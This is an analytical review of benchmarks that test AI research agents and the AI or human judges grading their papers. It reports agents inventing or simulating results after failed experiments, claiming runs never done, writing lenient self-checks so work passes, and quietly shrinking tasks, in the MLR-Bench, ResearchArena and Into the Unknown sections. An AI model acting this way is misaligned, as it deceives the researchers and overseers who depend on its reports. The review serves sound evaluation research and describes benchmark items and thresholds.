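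Scores for the earlier stages were much higher and did little to distinguish better work from worse. Ideas from Ministral-8B, a small model, averaged 7.68 overall, compared with 8.11 for those from the best models. The Claude judge gave an overall score of 8 to all 201 of o4-mini's proposals and all 201 of Claude's, though some must have been better than others.

### Comparing the judge with human reviewers

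To test the judge, Chen and colleagues recruited ten people who had reviewed for major machine-learning conferences. Two of them independently scored each paper on the judge's criteria. They then compared the gap between the two human scores with the gap between each human score and the judge's. For example, if the reviewers give a paper 4 and 6 and the judge gives it 3, the human gap is 2 and the judge's gaps are 1 and 3. Across all the papers, the judge's gaps were not significantly larger than the human gaps on any criterion.

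This test can't establish the team's conclusion that the judge agrees well with human reviewers, because with few papers a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. More seriously, a judge can score better on the measure by ignoring the paper.

A judge that gives every paper the same average score can agree with human reviewers better than they agree with each other. Suppose papers' true quality varies with a standard deviation of q, and each reviewer adds an independent error with a standard deviation of e. If both follow a normal distribution, two reviewers differ by 1.13e on average, while the judge differs from a reviewer by 0.80√(q² + e²). The judge's difference is smaller whenever q is smaller than e, meaning that reviewers' errors are larger than the real differences between papers. A correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones would show that the judge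 doesn't distinguish better papers from worse ones.

The two judges also disagreed. On ten tasks, MLR-Bench used them to compare its own harness, MLR-Agent, with AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system led by the company Sakana AI.

| Overall score | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4.25 |
| MLR-Agent | 2.20 | 5.70 | 3.95 |

Each judge clearly preferred a different system, although the systems' average scores were about equal. An evaluator who used only one judge would have been confident in a ranking that the other judge reversed. Claude had run MLR-Agent's experiments, so the Claude judge may have favoured its own model's work, but ten papers per system are too few to tell.

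### How the fabricated results came to light

In eight of the ten tasks, Claude Code reported results based on invented or placeholder data. The judge found many of these cases by reading the code. Human reviewers caught some from the numbers alone; one reviewer pointed out that random sampling should score about 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65.

Chen and colleagues then read the agent's logs. In the case they describe in detail, the experiment failed to run, and the agent wrote code to generate simulated results instead of reporting the failure. Agents did this even when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

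The human reviewers gave the papers an average soundness score of 4.42, while the model judge gave them 3.73. Both had access to the code, but the human reviewers mostly read the paper. The model may have been the better judge of soundness because it also went through the code.

In a further check, the two judges looked for specific kinds of fabrication, and people verified the evidence. More than half of each system's ten papers contained invented results, and more than half described methods that the code did not implement. Nearly all of AI Scientist-v2's papers had both faults. People checked only what the judges had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

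The result of eight in ten comes from only ten cases and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The model dates from early 2025, and newer agents have since gone through a larger test.

### ResearchArena: reviewers who can see the code

In May 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues released ResearchArena with the paper *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They gave three commercial agents short guidelines and a broad computer science topic, such as compilers or computer vision. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with K2.5. Each made three attempts at each of 13 topics, for a total of 117 papers.

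Two kinds of AI reviewer scored every paper from 0 to 10. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool calibrated to ICLR's scale, read only the manuscript. A panel of the three agents also saw the code, logs and output files, and looked up the references online. For comparison, the team gave the Stanford tool 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR 2025.

| Papers by | Reviewer who saw only the paper | Reviewers who also saw code and logs |
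|---|---|---|
| People, accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.59 |
| People, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | Not tested |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 |

Claude Code's papers look about as good as a typical ICLR submission when reviewers see only the manuscript. Every agent scores lower when reviewers also see the code and logs. The Stanford tool gave a Kimi paper on privacy 5.30, close to the average for rejected human papers, but all three members of the panel gave it 0, the score for fabricated or trivial work.

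But the two reviews used different reviewers as well as differing in access to the code. On the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi gave 5.7. If Kimi had been the only reviewer, Claude Code's papers would have averaged 6.2, higher than their score from the Stanford tool. A cleaner test would give the same reviewer each paper with and without its code. The panel also never saw the human papers, some of which would probably have lost points too.

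Codex rated its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers put Claude Code's ahead by about half a point. This could be favouritism, but Codex was also the best at finding fabricated results, and Claude Code's papers had more of them.

### Three ways the experiments failed

The best evidence in the study comes from people. Two members of the team checked each paper against its files, and they found three main problems:

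- Fabricated results: the numbers or methods in the paper don't match the code and its output.
- Underpowered experiments: the agent used, for example, one small dataset or one random seed when the claim needed several.
- Plan/execution mismatch: the agent planned a comparison or a control experiment and never ran it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report fabrication rates of 5% for Codex, 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code. These rates include only papers in which both the results and the experimental settings were wrong. Readers can use the counts on their project page, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, to calculate a broader rate that includes papers with either fault.

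| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results and settings both wrong | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Results or settings wrong | 13% | 72% | 100% |
| False references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Plan/execution mismatch | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Some of these faults are probably careless mistakes. A setting in the text that differs from the one in the code may be a slip, and most of the false references were to real papers with the wrong authors or venue. Other faults are hard to explain as carelessness, as in one paper where Kimi hard-coded the benchmark results and produced the individual "runs" by adding random variation to them.

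Codex was the most honest agent partly because it attempted less. It often described its work as a pilot study, used one small dataset and one model, and reported accurately on an experiment too small to establish much. An evaluator who measured only fabrication would rank it far ahead, although its papers scored slightly lower overall than Claude Code's.

Reviewers with access to the code can still miss problems. A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed to have tested 87 programs, but its files covered only 20. The panel gave it 5.33, well above the average for Claude Code, though reviewers were supposed to automatically reject any paper with results that the code could not produce. Another paper, which also got 5.33, closely resembled earlier work that it neither cited nor compared itself with. Reviewers need to know the field to notice this, because the code doesn't show it.

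The human inspectors judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference. They knew agents had written the papers, which may have made them stricter, but the mismatches they found are matters of fact.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a lack of computing power explained the agents' weakness. They had Codex repeat the eight topics that needed a graphics processor, this time on H100 chips, which are faster and have more memory. The panel's average score fell from 4.50 to 4.26, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the agents' weakness is in designing experiments.

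This is convincing for Codex, but Codex was the only agent they retested, and it was the least likely to benefit. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper on average, against 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi, and a faster chip won't enlarge a study that was planned as a pilot. Kimi stopped after about four hours per paper, while Claude Code worked for 13, so Kimi's problem was clearly not a lack of time.

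### The AI Scientist: a paper for human reviewers

The AI Scientist, first released in 2024, produces ideas, experiments and papers automatically. Chen and colleagues tested its second version, AI Scientist-v2. Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to ordinary peer review and reported the results in a journal article, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026).

The team chose the ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which collects cases where promising methods disappoint. The organisers agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three AI-written papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and according to Sakana AI it scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. The other two fell short. The organisers said they would very likely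 have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it, as planned for any AI-written paper that passed.

By early 2025, a system had for the first time written a paper, with no human editing, that satisfied blind reviewers at a workshop. The test wasn't designed to suit a machine, but it was fairly easy. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main conference. If each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, a system submitting three would get at least one accepted about 66% of the time. The successful paper also reported a negative result, which this workshop welcomes and many others don't. When Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves, they judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

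How they chose the three papers matters even more. At each stage, people picked the most promising outputs, partly by checking whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. They therefore screened out the kind of failure that a reviewer with only the manuscript is least able to see. Chen and colleagues ran the same version with o4-mini once per task, without this filter, and nearly all of its papers had invented results. The workshop experiment shows what the system could produce when people selected its outputs, but it doesn't measure how often the system produced sound work.

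### Why polish misleads

A reviewer who sees only the text has to judge the experiment from its description. This works tolerably well with human authors, because people usually struggle to give convincing detail about an experiment they haven't run, and inventing results could end their careers. Good tables and a careful discussion of limitations in their papers are therefore some evidence of good work. A language model can write both in a few minutes without running anything. Its invented results may even look better than real ones, because real experiments produce awkward numbers that need explaining.

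ResearchArena has some evidence of this effect. The Stanford tool gave higher scores to Codex's and Kimi's papers on topics that needed a graphics processor than to their papers on topics that didn't. The panel with the code rated Codex's two groups about equally and scored Kimi's papers lower on the topics that needed a graphics processor, at 3.19 compared with 3.69. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that fields such as computer vision have familiar baselines and figures that make a paper look good, but their experiments are harder to run correctly.

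An agent's reviews of its own work can be just as misleading. Kimi reviewed and revised its ideas before starting experiments, and the scores it gave them rose in every round, by 3 points on average. Both kinds of reviewer still rated its papers lowest.

### Is human peer review any better?

Defenders of AI reviewers can reply that human review is a poor standard. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Lu and colleagues report that one committee rejected 52% of the papers the other had accepted. They compare this result with their own Automated Reviewer, which uses o4-mini to predict ICLR's decisions.

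| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Accepted papers that it rejects | 52% | 17% |
| Rejected papers that it accepts | 17% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The Automated Reviewer and the human committee have the same balanced accuracy, but their error rates are almost exactly reversed. Given 100 papers that all deserved rejection, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 52 and a human committee about 17. Accepting bad papers is the worse mistake for an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent's papers are good. The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences with different acceptance rates.

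In ResearchArena, human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points above rejected ones, while the Stanford tool's gap was only 0.25. This also seems to favour people, but the comparison is unfair to the tool because the human scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted, which made a large gap inevitable. A fairer comparison would be between the tool and a second group of human reviewers who had no part in the decision.

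AI reviewers may also be more consistent than people. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of papers. This is a strict standard, because even a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would meet it for only about as many papers. Two human committees that disagree about half of the accepted papers are much less consistent than that.

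The defence is right that a single human verdict is a weak test, and this weakens the workshop result. But averaging many reviews reduces only random errors, not errors that all the reviewers share. If an invented table looks plausible, a hundred careful readers of the manuscript may all believe it. Human reviewers are no less likely to be fooled this way than models. Voss also reports that GPTZero found more than 50 hallucinated claims in ICLR 2026 submissions that several human reviewers had missed.

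The materials a reviewer can see therefore seem to matter more than whether the reviewer is a person. Models have an advantage here because they can check every number in 117 papers against the logs, which few volunteers would agree to do. They are more useful for such checks than for an overall verdict, though some of the checks need a domain scientist to specify them.

In *ScientistTwo* (2026), Nam, Yoon and colleagues report that a Google system beat the best published result on 86 of 107 research problems and wrote a paper on each success. The Stanford tool gave these papers an average score of 5.7, above the average for accepted papers at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 027* that the main evaluation of these AI-written papers also comes from AI. The score is weak evidence of quality, because the same tool did poorly at separating accepted from rejected papers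 in ResearchArena.

The team's audit is more informative. They reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, compared each written method with its implementation, and looked up all 1,814 references, none of which were invented. Evidently, agents can now write papers without the fabrication that Chen and colleagues found in 2025. The audit doesn't cover whether the improvements are important, and the system started from problems that people had already posed rather than finding its own.

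## Into the Unknown: scientists set conditions for unanswered questions

In *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark released in October 2026, an agent receives an existing paper and writes a follow-up on a question that nobody has answered yet. A scientist who knows the problem decides beforehand what an acceptable paper must contain. In MLR-Bench, by contrast, reviewers give their overall opinion of a finished paper.

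Ten scientists contributed the 15 problems, each based on one of their own papers. All but one of the papers have an author who works, or used to work, at a US national laboratory. The subjects range from plasma physics to colour vision. The scientists proposed follow-up work that, as far as they knew, nobody had published, and that would be worth publishing if done well.

About half the problems give the agent no score to improve. One is to find out whether the eye's three kinds of colour-sensitive cell explain why people see a large colour difference as smaller than the sum of the small steps within it. Another is to find where a theory of how laser beams exchange energy in a plasma stops working. The agent has to decide which experiments would answer the question.

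A paper must meet all of the scientist's conditions to deliver what the scientist asked for, but one that does could still be uninteresting. Agents see every condition before they start, so unlike on ResearchClawBench, they can't lose marks for failing to guess the judge's criteria.

### From a question about noise to a graded condition

One problem builds on a 2026 paper about calculating the Berry phase with a quantum computer. If the conditions around a quantum system change slowly and then return to their starting values, the system's wave function comes back shifted by an angle. The Berry phase is the part of this angle that depends only on the path the conditions took. In some materials it can only be 0 or π, and physicists can use its value to identify which of two topological phases the material is in. A small error is harmless, because 0.9π is still closer to π than to 0, but a large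 error gives the wrong topological phase. Real quantum computers are noisy, so the scientist proposed finding out how much hardware noise the method can tolerate before it gives the wrong answer.

Claude Opus 5 expanded each scientist's short proposal into a full task description and a list of conditions, which the scientist then edited line by line. The method in the Berry phase problem combines a phase read directly from the quantum computer with one calculated from measurements along the path. The draft had a serious gap because it let the agent treat the calculated phase as exact. The resulting noise limit would have applied mainly to the readout and probably been too optimistic. The revised task requires noise in both phases.

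This change led to two graded conditions. The scientific condition requires the agent to have run the measurements for the calculated phase under the same noise as the readout. The integrity condition requires the noise to have come from simulating noisy circuits with a limited number of measurements. Without that condition, an agent could work out the exact answer, add a random number to it and call the result hardware noise. A judge can check both conditions in the code and logs without knowing how much noise the method tolerates.

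GLM-5.3's attempt shows why the logs matter. While the first of its four reference cases was still running, the agent wrote that it had run all four. That case then gave a Berry phase of 0.21π instead of the exact answer, π, which put the result on the wrong side of the line between the two phases.

Scientists made 112 such edits across the benchmark. Another draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, which the final version defines as at least four.

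### Three tests and two pass marks

The conditions form a rubric tree like PaperBench's, and the benchmark groups them into three tests:

- Integrity: the paper's numbers trace back to recorded outputs, its description matches the code, and the agent did the work it claims to have done.
- Completeness: the agent supplied the required files, such as a plan dated before the final experiments, a log for every random seed and a record of abandoned attempts.
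- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's own standard for a successful follow-up.

A paper's score on each test is the share of conditions it meets. Under the strict rule, a paper must score 100% on all three tests. The team also reports how many papers reach 90% on each test. GPT-6 Astra grades every paper four times, and a condition counts as met only if at least three gradings mark it as met.

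The two rules can disagree about the same paper, as in this invented example.

| Test | Conditions | Met | Score | Strict rule | 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 20 | 19 | 95% | Fail | Pass |
| Completeness | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | Fail | Fail |
| Sufficiency | 30 | 28 | 93% | Fail | Pass |

The paper fails every test under the strict rule but passes two under the 90% rule. It fails completeness under both rules because missing even one condition in a test with fewer than ten brings the score below 90%.

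Under both rules, it doesn't matter which condition the paper missed. The strict rule looks harsh if the paper missed an integrity condition by misreporting a setting, and the 90% rule is far too lenient if it missed one by inventing its main result. It would make sense to require every condition whose failure would undermine the conclusion and apply the 90% rule to the rest, though the scientists would have to decide which are which.

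The strict rule also magnifies small differences in how often agents meet each condition. Each paper has about 18 integrity conditions. An agent that met each one independently 98% of the time would pass the integrity test on about 70% of its papers, while one that met each 90% of the time would pass on 15%.

### No valid papers

The team tested nine agents on all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. Agents received the original paper's code and data, and had internet access and no time limit. They had eight H200 GPUs for six of the problems and a server with 32 virtual processors for the other nine. Because agents had often stopped before finishing in early tests, the team restarted each agent when it stopped and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the paper complete.

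No paper passed all three tests under the strict rule, because none passed sufficiency. One paper, by GPT-6 Astra, passed both integrity and completeness, while 114 failed integrity. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed each test.

| Agent | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
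| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given these counts, at most eight of the 135 papers could have passed all three tests even under the 90% rule, so the strict rule alone does not explain the low scores.

Agents that score zero still differ widely. Astra met 97.8% of the integrity conditions and 83.6% of the others, while GLM-5.3 met 54.4% and 44.3%. An agent can also improve a lot without producing a valid paper. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity conditions and its successor, Opus 5.5, met 90.4%, but both score zero on the benchmark's main measure.

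Many of the failures were in procedure and record-keeping. Required files were missing or inadequate in 128 papers, and 120 broke a requirement about the method. Fewer papers, 83, missed a scientific target. Under the strict rule, a paper fails if a required log is missing, even when a scientist might excuse the omission because the result is important.

Working longer didn't seem to help. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically worked for 19.5 hours per paper and Astra for 1.3 hours. Slower agents did worse on average, but a given agent did about equally well on its long and short runs.

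### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Among the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 had numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones. *Beyond fabrication*, an outside analysis of the same papers, gives typical examples. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. A judge can catch such errors by comparing the paper with the logs. The inflated claims that agents made on InnovationEval are harder to catch this way because they were often literally accurate.

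The outside researchers also traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They found 53 that the corresponding experiment did not support, but 47 of these appeared elsewhere in the agent's files. For example, one paper credited its new method with a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992, but the figure came from a run of the baseline. *Beyond fabrication* concludes that agents on this benchmark mostly attach real numbers to the wrong experiment and seldom invent them.

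This conclusion is weaker than the count suggests, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. When the researchers slightly altered the reported numbers, 88% of the altered values also matched something in the files, so an invented number would usually look like a misplaced one. The fidelity of 0.9992 was probably a mix-up. But one paper reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the only 1.57 in the files was a step's running time in seconds. The share of invented numbers could be well above six in 53.

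The distinction matters more to developers than to readers, who can't rely on either kind of number. If agents mostly mix up their results, a tool that copies each number into the paper from a labelled results file would prevent many errors. It would do much less to stop an agent from reporting experiments it never ran.

### How the agents went wrong

The team examined the records of 64 runs for three weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 proposed where each occurred, and three of the researchers checked its findings. All three agreed on 156 of the 192 judgments before any discussion.

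The most common weakness was lenient self-checking, which appeared in 58 runs. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but the program that launched its experiments included only one size. Fable then wrote a completeness check based on the launcher's list instead of its original plan. The check reported all 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started. In another run, GLM-5.3 accepted its paper after the paper passed all 21 checks, one of which was that the PDF had 11 pages.

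In 34 runs, the agent recognised a problem but did not go back to fix it. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a new way to predict the forces between atoms. Its method beat the existing one when trained on 80% of the data but did worse when trained on all of it. It also missed the target for learning from less data and did worse than the existing method on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve the method, Sol reported the failures honestly and stopped. A human researcher might have done the same after a year of work, but Sol had no deadline, and its runs typically took about three hours.

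In 21 runs, agents also narrowed the task without permission. One problem required image-processing experiments with 64 filters. GLM-5.3 noted that this was feasible and estimated that six runs would take 30 hours, but it used 16 filters with fewer and smaller images. It then treated success at the smaller scale as meeting the requirement. On another problem, it worked under an eight-hour limit that was not in its recorded instructions.

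Researchers often reduce the scale of an experiment, and *Into the Unknown* acknowledges that such changes can be reasonable. But a student would normally ask the supervisor first, and the agents had nobody to ask. An evaluator could let agents propose changes to the scientist during a run, but the scientist would have to be available and treat every agent alike.

The audit doesn't establish that these weaknesses caused the failures. The team chose the three categories in advance and had no fully successful papers for comparison. The examined runs also include none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents that ever passed the integrity test. There is some evidence linking lenient self-checking to failure, since it occurred in only six of the 12 examined runs by Sol, the third agent, but in all 52 by agents that never passed. Part of that link is to be expected, because an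 agent that checks its work badly is likely to leave errors for the judge to find.

### GPT-6 Astra as judge and contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and came out well ahead on integrity, so this result needs independent support.

The benchmark's developers asked the original papers' authors to review follow-ups by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without telling them which agent had written each one. The developers then compared the authors' criticisms with the judge's verdicts.

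| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the conditions | Judge agrees, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper did what was asked | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The conditions capture what the scientists wanted from a follow-up, but less of what makes a paper good. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method, although the judge had rated the same discussion as substantive.

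This study measures whether the judge detects faults that experts notice, but not how often it fails a paper for something an expert would dismiss, so the judge could be much too strict and still do well. The study also can't show whether Astra favours its own papers, because Astra wrote none of the papers reviewed.

The developers also had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade 52 papers four times. Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the papers and Opus for 69.2%, so the developers chose Astra. But a judge with a stable bias would also give consistent verdicts.

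*Beyond fabrication* provides the better evidence on favouritism. The outside researchers had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same conditions. The table shows the average share of integrity conditions each judge marked as failed.

| Papers by agents from | Papers | Judged by GPT-6 Astra | Judged by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
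| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges rank the three groups in the same order, so the OpenAI agents' lead is unlikely to come only from an OpenAI model doing the grading. Opus was more lenient overall, and most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference in leniency between groups could easily be chance in a sample this small. Opus passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity and Astra passed six. Another judge could therefore have given considerably more than the 21 passes in the full benchmark, and nobody has checked which judge was right on the disputed conditions.

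The outside researchers also wrote a program that traces a paper's numbers to the result files without using a language model. It looks for a matching value and compares the words around the two, then certifies the number only if it matches better than slightly altered values do. People agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications they checked. The program certified 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63% in Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. It misses about two thirds of properly supported numbers, so a low percentage doesn't mean that most of an agent's numbers are wrong. It could process only four of Astra's 15 papers, but there is no reason to expect it to favour OpenAI.

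The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is more troubling. The judge rated Opus almost as highly as Sol on integrity, but the program certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. One possible reason is that each paper has only two or three conditions about tracing numbers, and they cover the main results. Opus may report those correctly but be careless with the rest. If so, some of its four passes were graded more leniently than they appear.

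Differences between agents may also come partly from their harnesses. *Beyond fabrication* reports that the software's check for a complete submission failed to run for some of the Claude agents much more often than for others.

### Would a human scientist pass?

*Into the Unknown* states that nobody has yet pursued the 15 directions, so there are no human papers to grade as a baseline.

Many scientists would probably fail the strict rule at their first attempt. *Beyond fabrication* cites a study that used statcheck, a program that recalculates the statistics in psychology papers, and found at least one inconsistency in about half of them. Such inconsistencies are only one kind of error, and few scientists keep a dated plan, a log for every seed and a record of every abandoned idea. But a scientist with the full list of conditions and no deadline could correct most such faults before submitting.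 The agents had the same list and several chances to use it. In half of the papers, agents also claimed experiments that never took place, which would be a serious matter for a scientist.

A direct comparison would require researchers in each field to write papers from the same task descriptions, and the judge to grade them without knowing who wrote them. This could take months per problem. It would be faster to apply the integrity conditions, suitably adapted, to those of the 15 original papers whose code and logs survive. If those papers also failed, the strict rule would be a poor standard for agents.

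Human attempts would also help show whether all the conditions can be met, which nobody knows. Without a reference solution, the only assurance is the scientist's judgment, and a scientist can be wrong about research that nobody has done. One problem requires a training method that uses a fifth as many random measurements without losing accuracy on any of three datasets, and perhaps no such method exists. Another is to find out whether a modified quantum model reproduces the behaviour of a plasma, but its success conditions require the two to agree at four or more settings, so an honest negative answer would fail. The Berry phase problem is better in this respect, because a low noise limit is as acceptable as a high one.

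The benchmark may also become easier for future agents even if they are no better at research. The developers have published the agents' papers, code and logs along with the judge's comments, and agents are allowed to search the internet. A future agent could find nine earlier attempts at its problem with their faults marked.

All 15 problems are computational, so an agent that found a bug or missed a target could use more computing time to rerun the experiment, but few did so as often as they should have.

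## Autonomous Science Bench: choosing experiments under a fixed budget

In October 2026, Wen and Liu released Autonomous Science Bench, which gives an agent a fixed budget of measurements. The agent orders them in batches from a program that stands in for a laboratory. The results arrive immediately, but once the agent has used up its budget, it can't get more measurements by working longer.

The benchmark has six *campaigns*. In each one, the agent chooses a batch of designs, sees how they performed and uses the results to choose the next batch.

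| Campaign | What the agent looks for | Rounds × batch size | Designs it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | More active variants of an enzyme that cuts DNA | 4 × 96 | 20,000 |
| Biosensor | Variants of a protein that respond to lead but not to zinc | 3 × 10 | 677 |
| Propylene | Copper alloys that help turn carbon dioxide into propylene | 3 × 20 | 736 |
| Suzuki | Good conditions for a reaction that drug chemists often use | 4 × 48 | 2,764 |
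| Oxygen evolution | Metal oxides that help release oxygen from water | 4 × 48 | 3,419 |
| Coercivity | Iron, cobalt and nickel alloys that resist losing their magnetisation | 4 × 16 | 604 |

The budgets cover 2% to 11% of the available designs. Five campaigns replay measurements from published studies, while the propylene campaign uses a model that the original researchers fitted to their own experiments.

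### The Suzuki campaign from start to finish

The Suzuki–Miyaura reaction uses a palladium catalyst to join two molecules, one carrying boron and the other usually a halogen such as chlorine or iodine. The amount of product depends on the solvent, the base and the ligand, a molecule that binds to the palladium and changes how it behaves. A chemist who has found good conditions for one pair of molecules often has to guess which of those conditions will work for related pairs.

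In a 2018 study, chemists at Pfizer tested 15 pairs of reactants. According to Chemistry World's *Automated flow chemistry system puts high-speed spin on drug discovery*, they used 11 ligands, 7 bases and 4 solvents, and also tried leaving out the ligand or the base. That makes 12 × 8 × 4 = 384 conditions for each pair, or 5,760 reactions in total.

The agent starts with all 1,152 results for three pairs that contain a chloride. These are a poor guide to the other twelve pairs, because chlorides need a different class of ligand. Franklin, Donaldson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Pfizer's results in *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set* and found that the chloride reacted worst, as chemists would expect from its strong carbon–chlorine bond. The choice of ligand mattered most, and general knowledge of chemistry isn't always enough to make that choice. Xantphos, which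 helps in many similar reactions, did worse than no ligand at all.

The agent can choose from 2,764 of the 4,608 reactions recorded for the other twelve pairs. In each of four rounds, it orders 48 reactions and sees their yields before ordering more. This gives it 192 reactions in total, an average of 16 per pair. If a ligand does well with a bromide, the agent can use its next orders to confirm this in other solvents or to find out whether the ligand also works with an iodide.

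After the last round, the agent writes a small program that scores any reaction from its description. The benchmark runs this program on the remaining 1,844 reactions, which the agent could not order. The program cannot access files or the internet. The agent has eight hours for the whole campaign, and Wen and Liu estimate that a human expert would need about ten.

### The discovery gate and the learning gate

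To succeed, the agent must pass two tests, which the benchmark calls gates. The *discovery gate* counts the good designs among those the agent measured. In the Suzuki campaign, a reaction counts as a standout if its conditions are among the 24 best of the 384 for its pair, and the agent needs 32 standouts. The pool contains 168 standouts, so an agent that chose 192 reactions at random would find about 12. Because the benchmark compares conditions only within a pair, the agent gains nothing by choosing mostly pairs that react easily.

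The *learning gate* tests how well the agent's program ranks the designs it never measured. The measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which researchers also use to evaluate search engines:

NDCG@k = (1/Z) × Σ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over i = 1 to k

Here rᵢ is the true value of the design the program ranks i-th, measured from a baseline, with values below it counted as 0. Z is the same sum for a perfect ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The logarithm gives the top ranks the most weight.

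Suppose three designs have true values of 3, 2 and 0, and the program swaps the first two. Its sum is 2/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 3.89. A perfect ranking would get 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.26, so the program scores 3.89/4.26, or about 0.91. Putting the zero-value design first, followed by the other two in the right order, would have scored 0.68.

The Suzuki and nuclease campaigns both use the top 100 places. The Suzuki campaign requires a score of 0.37, which is hard to reach because the program has to find the best reactions among 1,844 after the agent has measured only 16 for each pair. The nuclease campaign requires 0.42, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

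### Strategies that pass only one gate

An agent can find good designs without learning what makes them good. Wen and Liu showed this by picking the 192 best Suzuki reactions with full knowledge of the results. The selection had more than twice the required number of standouts, but a standard regression model fitted to it reached only 86% of the learning threshold. A likely reason is that the selection included almost no bad conditions to compare with the good ones. No agent could choose reactions this way, but a strategy available to agents has the same weakness on the biosensor campaign. It picks the variants that combine the most mutations from the study's catalogue and ignores all the results. It finds 23 hits, two more than required, but reaches only 70% of the learning threshold.

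A strategy can also learn well but find too few good candidates. Spreading the orders evenly over alloys with little iron produces a good model of coercivity but finds too few of the best alloys. On the propylene campaign, the search method from the original study passes the learning gate but finds only four of the seven required hits.

Whether a user needs both depends on the project. A company needs a good model if it expects to work on further pairs, but not if it only wants conditions for these twelve. The Suzuki learning gate doesn't directly test whether a model works on new pairs, because the held-out reactions involve the same twelve. The oxygen-evolution campaign comes closer to testing this kind of generalization, because the agent can order only oxides of two or three metals and its program has to rank oxides of four.

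### Checks against passing without experiments

The score doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its results. Agents on several other benchmarks reported results they had never obtained, but doing so wouldn't help them here. The laboratory program runs separately from the agent and records every order and result in a ledger that the agent can't change. It also rejects batches of the wrong size and designs that the agent has already measured. A verifier then grades the ledger and the agent's program.

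An agent might still pass without needing the results of its experiments. To find out how, Wen and Liu tried simple strategies on every campaign. *Zero-measurement predictors* measure nothing and rank the held-out designs using a rule or a model of the starting data. *Static strategies* measure designs according to a fixed plan, whatever the results.

The thresholds depend on these strategies and on a reference solution that Wen and Liu wrote for each campaign. The reference solution must pass both gates with at least 10% to spare. Static strategies must fail at least 90% of the time when the team redraws the split between orderable and held-out designs, and zero-measurement predictors must fail the learning gate as often. No discovery gate should require more than half of the good designs available.

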